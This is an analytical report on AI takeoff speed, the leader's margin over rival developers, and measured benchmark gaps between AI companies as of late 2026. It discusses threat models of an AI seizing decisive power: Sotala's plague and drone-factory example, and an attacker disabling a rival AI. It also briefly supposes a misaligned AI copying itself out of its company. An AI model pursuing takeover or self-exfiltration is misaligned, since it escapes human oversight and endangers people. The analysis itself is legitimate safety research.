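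Yudkowsky's main answer is that modest changes can bring enormous gains in ability when they cross a threshold. A human brain is only a few times the size of a chimpanzee's and follows much the same plan, yet only humans built cities and spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting apes for their ability to do science, whereas AI companies work directly on making their systems useful, so they should pick up the intermediate gains.

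Yudkowsky's 2013 report also compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom sets off, on average, slightly fewer than one other and explodes if it sets off slightly more. The parameter r has a similar threshold at 1. But a chain reaction goes through many generations in a fraction of a second, so a tiny excess quickly becomes an explosion. Each software doubling takes weeks or months, so at first it matters little whether r is just above or just below 1, as the table shows. The analogy works much better if r is 2 or 3 than if it is close to Davidson and Houlden's median.

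Yudkowsky also answers that economic output is the wrong thing to watch. An AI could become extremely capable before companies reorganise around it, regulators approve what it designs or anyone builds the factories it needs, so world output could look ordinary until very late in a takeoff.

The last few years partly support each of them. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts how models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Weaker versions came first, as Christiano expected, and everyone could see them. But world output hasn't come close to doubling in four years. If growth stayed at 3% for three years, it would have to reach 83% in the fourth to meet Christiano's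 test. If AI becomes superintelligent before 2030 and the economy then takes off, the takeoff will almost certainly be fast by that test.

Christiano now treats something like a fast takeoff as a serious possibility. In November 2026 he estimated a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year, and he sees a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Some of what he wrote in 2018 is still consistent with this view, because ability can rise very quickly without sudden jumps, and an AI might be able to seize power without first doubling the size of the economy.

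### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project published the latest update to its model in August 2026. The model measures takeoff from the *automated coder* to superintelligence. The automated coder is the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Project defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans exceed the typical professional.

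In the update, AI Futures Project began simulating the leading company's training runs, because a better algorithm has no effect until someone trains a model with it. This change makes the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. However, Lifland raised the estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste after an early look at work by P-Zero Research, whose preliminary results suggest that Anthropic's Opus 5 matches expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

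Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, who wrote the update, each adjusted the model's takeoff forecast by judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo made takeoff faster. Halstead narrowed the range. He limited very long takeoffs because AI would speed up chip production, and he made some of the shortest last at least six months because real research has more steps than the model includes. His adjustment applies to an earlier endpoint, AI that matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

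Lifland's own median for the full distance is about two years, with a one in five chance of ten years or more, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The interview appeared in August but apparently took place before the spring. By the definitions used here, Lifland's median is narrowly a slow takeoff.

Patel's change of mind in November 2026 went further. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and thinks these AIs will make so much progress in one year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel calls this superintelligence, but it is the same as Halstead's nearer endpoint and well short of the Project's definition. Much of the difference in how dramatic these forecasts sound comes from their different endpoints.

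Patel starts from mathematics, where AI has been solving well-defined problems very quickly without showing much ability to pose deep new questions. That is a serious weakness in mathematics, where the point is to understand new ideas. Patel thinks it matters far less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know which training recipe works and can find out by trying it. As an example, Patel cites an AI researcher's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

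The compute objection also weakens Patel's analogy, because checking a proof takes almost no compute, while checking a training recipe for a large model can take a great deal. AI could generate promising recipes far faster than anyone could test them at full size. The analogy therefore depends on small experiments being a good guide to large ones.

Erdil puts the chance of a long-running software explosion within three years at 10–20%, and does not expect full automation until around 2040. Kokotajlo puts the same chance above 50%. Both estimates depend on whether AI will fully automate its own research in that period and on how fast progress would then be. Someone who gave full automation a 50% chance, and a long-running explosion a 30% chance if it happened, would arrive at 15%, the middle of Erdil's range. So Erdil may disagree with Lifland more about when takeoff starts than about how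 fast it would be.

Kokotajlo also expects today's obvious limitations, such as needing far more data than a person to learn something new, to disappear soon after AI takes over AI research. If they didn't, AI could become superhuman at AI research but stay clumsy at other tasks for some time, and the leading developer might then have more trouble stopping its rivals than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests.

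Large surveys give a broader range of opinion but are less informative about speed. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technology could progress more than ten times faster within five years. A majority thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being right. The survey also got very different answers to two nearly equivalent questions. As AI Futures Project points out, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation. According to Patel, models at the time still couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers.

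### What judgement can add

No one has observed AI taking over its own development, so every forecast of takeoff extends trends from before that point to conditions after it. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* includes a disclaimer that there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively and that the forecast relies substantially on intuition. In December 2025, Kokotajlo trusted the newer model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and expected little new evidence about speed in the coming year. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than exact parameter values.

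This makes agreement between forecasts less reassuring. In August the Project used three methods to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, based on how long a coding task AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three dates were close together, which is mildly encouraging, but the same few people chose the numbers for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also estimate only when the takeoff would start, not how fast it would be.

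The Project has a better claim to a track record on progress toward full automation. It estimates that AI has progressed at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which is good for a detailed scenario. But accuracy about this period is weak evidence about what happens afterwards, because the feedback loop has barely begun.

Forecasts of when takeoff would start also change quickly. Over three months, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). For the later milestone of fully automated AI research, Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2028 in a July interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). By the November debate, Kokotajlo thought 2027 slightly more likely than not. New evidence can justify large changes, but a forecast that moves by a year in four months can't support plans that depend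 on the exact date.

People also misjudge takeoff speed when they subtract one forecast date from another. Lifland's median was 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AI matching top experts, which seems to imply a gap of three years, but his median for the gap itself was about fifteen months. The difference between the medians doesn't match the median gap because both dates have a long tail of late possibilities. Anyone who infers a slow takeoff from two published dates may therefore misread what the forecaster believes.

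Judgement is more useful for finding what a disagreement depends on, such as the one over whether a later takeoff would be faster. In the Project's model, early dates go with fast takeoffs because strong effects of automation produce both. Kokotajlo suspects that the opposite could be true, because by a later date the world would have far more compute for automated researchers to use as soon as they arrived. For the same reason, Kokotajlo warned in the July interview that if governments agreed to stop short of self-improving AI and the agreement later collapsed, developers might resume the race with ten or a hundred times as much compute. Kokotajlo therefore wants any such agreement to require that data centres built under it be destroyed if it breaks down.

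Since August, the Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it. They describe what would happen without the kind of law the Project is asking for.

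## Models of whether the leader's margin grows or shrinks

A forecast of takeoff speed estimates how quickly one developer's AI will improve. Whether that developer also pulls away from its rivals depends on how far behind they start and how much of its progress reaches them.

### Whether takeoffs overlap

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between the leading project and the next. If the second project is six months behind, the leader finishes a three-week takeoff before the second begins its own. In a five-year takeoff, the second project begins while the leader is still at an early stage, and others may well join them. According to Grace, Bostrom puts the gap in past technological races at a few months to a few years.

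Bostrom distinguishes fast takeoffs of minutes to days, moderate ones of months or years, and slow ones of decades or centuries, according to Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias. If rival projects are a few months to a few years apart, fast takeoffs would rarely overlap and slow ones almost always would. Moderate takeoffs could go either way. Most of the recent forecasts of one to a few years are moderate on this scale, so Bostrom's comparison is least decisive for the cases forecasters now take most seriously.

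Two developers whose takeoffs overlap can still end up far apart, because progress may speed up towards the end. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the climb from 0 to 1 takes eighteen months, but the part from 0.5 to 1 takes only the last three. A rival following the same path six months later would trail by 0.06 when the leader started and by 0.71 when the leader finished, even though their takeoffs would overlap for a year.

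Hanson objects that Bostrom treats the rest of the world as if it stood still, when better software also helps everyone else write better software. If this feedback is nearly as strong outside the leading project as inside it, the leader gains little. Bostrom defines the *crossover* as the point after which an AI's own work drives most of its further improvement. Grace similarly comments that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A private lead therefore has little chance to compound until the leader's own AI does most of the leader's research.

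### Time leads and capability leads

Suppose the second developer follows the leader's path exactly, three months later. The time lead stays at three months, but the capability lead depends on how fast capability doubles.

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in three months | The leader's AI is ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| year | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| month | 3 | 8 |
| week | 13 | about 8,000 |

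The middle row is roughly the starting pace in Davidson and Houlden's median case. The last row requires a much stronger assumption, that weekly doublings continue for at least three months.

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that being two years behind normally means having slightly worse AI, not having none. The essay makes an exception only for a hard takeoff, in which an AI crosses a threshold and improves itself without limit. But in the table, the same three-month gap matters more as progress speeds up, even without a threshold, and a developer could move from the first row to the second without any single breakthrough.

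Economic output could behave in the same way. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers growth that keeps accelerating because AI lets countries turn output into more labour, which produces more output. In its formula, a country that starts with output Y₀ has output Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after time t, where k sets the pace. If one country starts with twice the output of another, it has six times as much when it is 80% of the way to the date at which the formula gives it infinite output, and eleven times as much at 90%, although the smaller country stays the same number of years behind.

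Real growth would hit limits long before that date. Once the leader's AI stopped improving, a rival three months behind would catch up completely in three months. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) notes that a gap has to last long enough for somebody to use it, and gives the example of an AI that can break into a rival's system but still needs time to take full control of it.

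### Kokotajlo's model and its mistake

The rival in the table neither copies the leader nor shares anything with it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, considered the case where developers share some of their progress. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's view that takeoff would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, and still put the chance that a single project or AI would become able to dominate the world at 30% or more.

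In Kokotajlo's toy model, a leading project can extend its advantage without innovating faster than everyone else combined, contrary to a common objection. Each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them, and it can use its own hoard plus everything that anyone has published. The rest of the world may discover far more in total, but no single rival can use all of it, because the rivals hoard too. The project with the largest hoard can therefore use the most ideas, and its advantage grows if having more ideas speeds up research.

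Kokotajlo then judged from history that a 30-year lead would have been enough to take over the world at various times since the Industrial Revolution. If progress were ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead would be three years to about four months. Kokotajlo imagined a leader whose one-year lead shrank to six months through spying, leaks and sales, and likened those six months to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. The correct range is 5 to 50 years, so a six-month lead would meet the 30-year standard only if progress were at least sixty times faster.

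Kokotajlo's own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) identified a bigger problem and withdrew the argument. Kokotajlo had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. If every project hoards all its ideas, the projects are like two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, while the time between them shrinks a great deal.

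Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a month. The leader is three months ahead. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a month and can close the same 300-idea gap in about nine days. To stay three months ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 ideas.

The leader might also be a little faster than its rival. Suppose both gain 900 published ideas a month, and the leader adds 120 of its own while the rival adds 100. After a year at the higher speed the leader is 540 ideas ahead, nearly twice as many as before, but the rival needs only about sixteen more days to reach the total the leader has at that point.

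Speeding everyone up therefore doesn't by itself help the leader, because the time lead it needs for domination shrinks by the same factor as the lead it has. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff of this kind would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo replied "Maybe". The answer depends largely on how much an extra idea is worth. If the leader's advantage grows from 300 ideas to 540 in a year while the rival's stock grows from 1,000 to 13,000, the advantage falls from 30% of the rival's stock to about 4%. An advantage from one decisive weapon wouldn't be diluted in this way.

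After the correction, the one clear way for the leader to gain a large lead is to do a large share of the world's research and keep it private. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. If the takeoff compresses a hundred years of ordinary progress into a few years, a company that makes 30% of that progress and shares none of it ends up thirty years ahead of a rival that has only the shared 70%. A company that makes 10% ends up ten years ahead. These are best cases for the leader, because rivals would have private discoveries of their own and some of the leader's would leak.

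### Adding copying to an accelerating takeoff

In Gan's model, the follower does its own research and also copies the leader. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research is about an eighth as fast as the leader's, and copying closes about 11% of the gap each month. At the start, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. Gan chose these values to fit a scenario by the AI Futures Project and doesn't present them as estimates of any real country.

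If both sides go at full speed, the follower in Gan's equations is at about 0.35 when the leader reaches 1. The leader was at that level about five months earlier, so copying has cut the original six-month delay by only one month. Over the same period, the capability gap has grown from 0.06 to about 0.65. Kokotajlo was right that sharing shortens a lead measured in time, but on these assumptions the acceleration at the end of takeoff widens the capability gap more than copying narrows it.

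Gan calls the delay of five or six months the *calendar lag*, the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Gan distinguishes this from *catch-up time*, which is how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The two are equal only if the follower would cover the same ground as fast as the leader did. In Gan's example, the calendar lag is six months but the catch-up time is twelve, because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes and has to rely on its own slower research.

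Catch-up time also depends on computing power. The same follower would catch up in 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader. If both sides paused while their computing power kept growing, a follower that secretly broke the pause at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but one that broke it after two years would need less than six. Such a pause would therefore shorten the leader's time lead even though the gap in capability wouldn't change.

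### What erodes a lead

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, noted that researchers at the largest companies regularly presented their work at conferences and posted it online, and that staff and interns took ideas with them when they moved. A company that forbids publication may lose talented young recruits, who want to build a reputation. Bostrom expected full openness to make the race tighter at the end, since only computing power and data would then separate developers.

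A rival can also steal the model itself. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale. A company at level five could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They doubt a few months of quick fixes could get a company to level four or five. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories drastically improve their security.

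A developer that steals the leader's weights may still be behind. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it can run only about a tenth as many copies, and it also needs people who know how to improve the model. Bostrom argues that even a project that closely watches the leader would take time to switch to the leader's approach. A participant in Grace's reading group wondered why such a project couldn't run the leader's code. Another replied that its computers might not suit the code, and that it might be slow to admit its own approach was going to lose. That delay could matter a great deal in a takeoff lasting weeks, but much less in one lasting two years.

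A developer can copy a better model without a break-in through *distillation*, which means training its own model on the better one's outputs. It can get those outputs by paying for access like any other customer. Forethought adds that merely showing something is possible can help rivals. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. According to Forethought, the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that followers may also have it easier if each increase in computing power and data brings a smaller gain than the last, because moving the frontier then takes more resources than catching up with it.

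A developer also needs money, and selling its AI gives rivals something to study. Christiano argued in Grace's reading group that a small group will usually sell or lease a new technology because it is more useful the more widely people use it. Forethought describes a possible scenario in which American companies would have abundant AI labour, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials would be elsewhere. Competing companies would rent their AI to, say, a German manufacturer, whose factories would then make the new robots. It would then be very hard to keep the technology in one country, since anyone can take a robot apart.

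Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that developers don't have to sell straight away. DeepMind had gone years without making a profit, and a leader might live on money from investors or government for about five years, which would cover a takeoff of one or two years. But Hanson points out in his review that a project which isolates itself gives up revenue that would have helped it grow, and the loss is likely to be larger if rivals are selling.

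### What extends a lead

In Forethought's single-company scenario, the first company to automate AI research rapidly improves its algorithms and uses its temporary lead to buy most of the world's AI chips. It can outbid its rivals because its demonstrations attract more investment and its better algorithms let it get more out of each chip. The software lead might have lasted months, but a hardware lead is harder to close because rivals can't copy chips by stealing a file. The company could also lobby for regulations that hold its competitors back.

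Forethought still thinks it unlikely that a company could then outgrow the rest of the world. The world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. If the company bought $1 trillion of it and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's. Forethought estimated a doubling time of about a year, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion by then. According to a later note, faster doubling becomes more plausible if the company starts with the AI it would have at the end of a software intelligence explosion.

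Secrecy especially helps large developers. Bostrom illustrates this with a model, admittedly too simple to be realistic, in which a project must find several separate ideas. Suppose a lone researcher would take about ten years on average to find any given idea. Within a year, a team of ten is 6.6 times as likely as a lone researcher to find one such idea, but about 13,000 times as likely to find five. If everyone publishes and only one idea is left to find, the team's advantage is only roughly proportional to its size. Openness therefore gives a small newcomer a better chance of taking the lead at the last moment.

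A developer can also keep its best model for its own use. Rivals then have no outputs to train on and may not know how far behind they are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that have agreed to slow down but can observe each other's progress only after deployment. A longer delay between developing a capability and deploying it lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, and makes breaking the agreement more tempting.

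Secrets might also become easier to keep. A LessWrong commenter on Forethought's article *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The commenter also thought it would be easy to stop the AIs from leaking, but that is true only if the AIs are aligned. A misaligned AI might have its own reasons to send a copy of itself elsewhere, and if a company's whole research staff is software, its most valuable secrets are easy to copy.

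Rivals can respond to secrecy by sharing among themselves. In Forethought's growth model, a country with 25% of world output can't outgrow the other 75% if the others trade freely, because the larger bloc grows faster. Kokotajlo doubted that AI developers would form such coalitions, since AI research depends on rare, clever people talking face to face. His view also implies that a successful coalition would be another project, which might itself win. This supports the idea that some project would dominate, but makes it less likely to be the *first* developer.

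### How large the margin has to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two ways AI could give a decisive advantage. There might be some level of capability that beats anything below it, in which case being slightly ahead would be enough. Or the advantage might depend on the size of the gap, so that, for example, level 30 would beat level 15 but not level 29. They find the second plausible, and if it holds, the size of the lead matters far more than being first.

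Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, avoid capability levels and compare three lengths of time. The *lag* is how much later the second AI starts its takeoff, the *attack time* is how long the first AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack that permanently disables the second, and the *defence time* is how long the second needs to protect itself. The first AI wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

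Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 10. The first AI then needs a lead of more than 20 days. It wins easily with a three-month lead, but if shared progress has cut that lead to 9 days, the rival's defence is ready on day 19, before the attack is complete.

The length of the takeoff cancels out of the condition because both AIs take equally long to take off. That seems to contradict Bostrom, but a faster takeoff could still matter indirectly by producing a more capable AI that needs less time to attack or defend. More developers make a single winner less likely because they shorten the lag and because the leader has to disable every rival before that rival's defence is ready.

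Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards a single winner, partly because research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. They acknowledge that defenders may have the advantage when both sides invest more. The AIs in their model would presumably invest a great deal, so the evidence from small investments may not apply to them.

Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* argues that debates about takeoff speed focus on too broad a question. To dominate, an AI needs some offensive ability that overcomes humanity's defences, but it doesn't have to be vastly better at everything. A fast takeoff would provide such an ability but isn't necessary. In Sotala's example, an AI becomes good enough at biological warfare to overwhelm defenders, and moderately good at logistics and production. It devastates society with plagues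 and builds its own infrastructure using drone factories it has bought legally. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so a small edge in the right field might be enough.

This weakens the case that a slow takeoff protects against domination, because a developer could match its rivals on average and still lead in the one ability that matters. But Sotala's example pits an AI against human defenders. Rivals with AIs of similar strength could use them to detect attacks and develop countermeasures, so the developer's edge would have to be in a field where even AI-assisted defence is slow.

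The attacker's goals also affect how large a margin it needs. Sotala notes that an AI that cares only about calculating digits of pi could accept everyone's death if it could keep its power supply running and rebuild afterwards. An AI that cares about people alive today would need a subtler method, and therefore more ability.

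## Measured gaps between developers and measured speed-up of AI research

Researchers can estimate how far apart AI developers are today, before any takeoff, by comparing released models. They can also check whether AI is already speeding up AI research.

### Turning a gap into months

A lead in test scores can be converted into a lead in time by finding when the leader first reached the follower's best score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model,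 was 177 days behind.

By this method, a model's lag grows by one day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 368, and the gap in capability jumped while the lag did not. The lag measures how old the follower's level of ability is, not how long Moonshot will need to reach 368, which is closer to what Gan calls catch-up time.

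The answer also depends on what counts as having caught up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent day on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index.

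Because the scores have margins of error, Epoch rebuilt the index many times from randomly resampled test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of those versions. That rule is generous, and requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright would make the gap six months. Dividing the 8-point difference in scores by the index's usual rate of progress, about 14 points a year, gives nearly seven months. The same data therefore support any figure from four to seven months, so only gaps measured by the same method can be safely compared.

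In October 2025, Epoch AI found an average gap of three months since January 2023, so the gap seems to have widened slightly. But it varies much more than that between individual releases. Raschka counts Llama 3.1 405B as 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 as 130, Kimi K3 as 95 and Amazon Ergo as 175.

### Public tests and private ones

Epoch warns that its figure may be too small, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. A comparison of 17 tests in the first half of 2026 set a series of score thresholds for each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model crossed each one. The gap was roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. On both kinds, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek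 released R1, and has grown since.

The private figure could be too large. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. The first model to cross a threshold has also often benefited from a little luck, which favours closed models if testers try more of them. Still, the private tests seem a better guide to what a trailing developer could do, since nobody will have trained its model on the particular catastrophe in question.

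Epoch found a similar gap on practical tasks when it gave six models 11 from its own work, such as drafting short research reports and building data tools (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The closed models did well on clearly defined tasks like coding and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those.

### Cybersecurity and Claude Mythos Preview

Cybersecurity matters more than most abilities here, because a leader could use it to disrupt its rivals and everyone else needs it for protection. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks of varying difficulty and a set of simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. One network requires a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert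 about 20 hours.

The best open-weight model in the test was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On the short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the long attack it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

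Three months later Epoch put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only that field. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160 on it, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

The two results are easier to reconcile given the jumps in cyber ability in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest gains AISI had seen since it began testing. The closed models that GLM-5.2 had matched by the summer all came from before those jumps, and AISI said that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. In October, GLM-5.3 was still slightly short of the level reached in April.

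Claude Mythos Preview is the closest thing in recent data to a sudden leap by one developer. It scored 165 on Epoch's cyber index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came within three points of it in the same month, and GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, passed it within about six months, reaching 171 by October. The best open-weight model remained five points behind. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Even so, the near-simultaneous arrival of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggests that both companies used similar methods and had similar growth in computing power. If one company had made a private discovery, its lead should have been wider and lasted longer.

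In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that downloadable models had already advanced so far that there was little point in arguing over who should have access to Mythos. AISI's scores don't support this if it means that these models had caught up with Mythos, but a model can be behind the leader and still be dangerous. In a later experiment, Epoch asked GLM-5.3 to exploit the time between a software company publishing a security fix and users installing it. Working alone in an offline test environment, the model broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, producing web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. The same approach failed on Chrome.

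For accumulating risk, the size of the lead matters less than when a trailing model crosses a dangerous threshold. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders who have the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Four to seven months is not long for that. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, and users can remove most of the safeguards. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

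### The gap among the leading companies

The open-weight gap is not the gap between the first developer and the second, because the second is another closed company. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch's general index at 169. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was at 166, about two and a half months behind at the usual rate of progress. On 9 November Anthropic moved ahead when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report. Before the end of the month OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined it at the top, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

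Epoch's published scores also show how long earlier leads lasted. For each model that set a record between August 2025 and April 2026, the table gives the number of days until a different company released a model that scored at least as high.

| Record | Company | Score | First match by another company | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October) | OpenAI | 150.3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
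| Gemini 3 Pro (November) | Google | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December) | OpenAI | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | OpenAI | 156.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March) | OpenAI | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | OpenAI | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

The median lead is 96 days, and none in the table lasted much more than four months. Several were shorter than they look, because a lead counts as over only when a rival's model fully matches the leader's score. Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days, well inside the margin of error, but the lead is counted as lasting another 70 days, until Claude Opus 4.7.

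In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company's rivals are three to nine months behind. The AI Futures Project later judged the real lead to be between zero and two months. If capability doubled every month during a takeoff, a lead of three to nine months would make the leader's AI between 8 and about 500 times as capable as its rival's, while a lead of zero to two months would make it at most four times as capable. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, the attacker needs a lead of more than 20 days, so a lead of a month or two would still be enough, but a tie would not.

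Which company leads also depends on the test. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics on its release but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from areas such as chip design, biology and law, but likewise found it weak at software engineering. A company could therefore be level with its rivals on average but ahead at work that speeds up AI research. Sotala's argument about decisive leads in a single field applies here too, since the most important field might be the one that produces better AI.

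On the same scores, nine other companies passed GPT-5 within a year of its release. Google did so after three months, Anthropic and xAI after six, and Z.ai and Meta after eight. Moonshot, Alibaba, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek followed by the end of July 2026, and some of these models were open-weight. Yudkowsky guessed that five more actors would have dangerous AI two years after the first. At today's pace, two years looks too long, since five other companies had passed GPT-5 after eight months. But GPT-5 was not the kind of AI he had in mind, and companies may guard a truly dangerous model much more closely.

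### Whether AI research is already speeding up

The record on Epoch's index has risen in nearly a straight line, at 14 points a year, since OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, progress would keep getting faster. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024 and put it at 90%. It also noted a 40% acceleration, in October 2024, in the evaluation group METR's tests of how long a task AI can complete.

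A better training method should produce a single step up followed by a straight line, while a feedback loop should make the line curve upwards. This is only rough evidence, though, because a point on the index isn't a fixed amount of ability. A 14-point gain this year may reflect a larger increase in useful skill than a 14-point gain last year.

The slope also depends on the resources companies put in. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. That growth alone would raise scores, though the increasing difficulty of finding new improvements would slow the rise. AI could therefore already be contributing a good deal to research without changing the slope, if its contribution only made up for slower growth in compute or harder problems. The line does rule out a recent speed-up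 anywhere near the eightfold jump that Davidson and Houlden expect when AI takes over all of the research.

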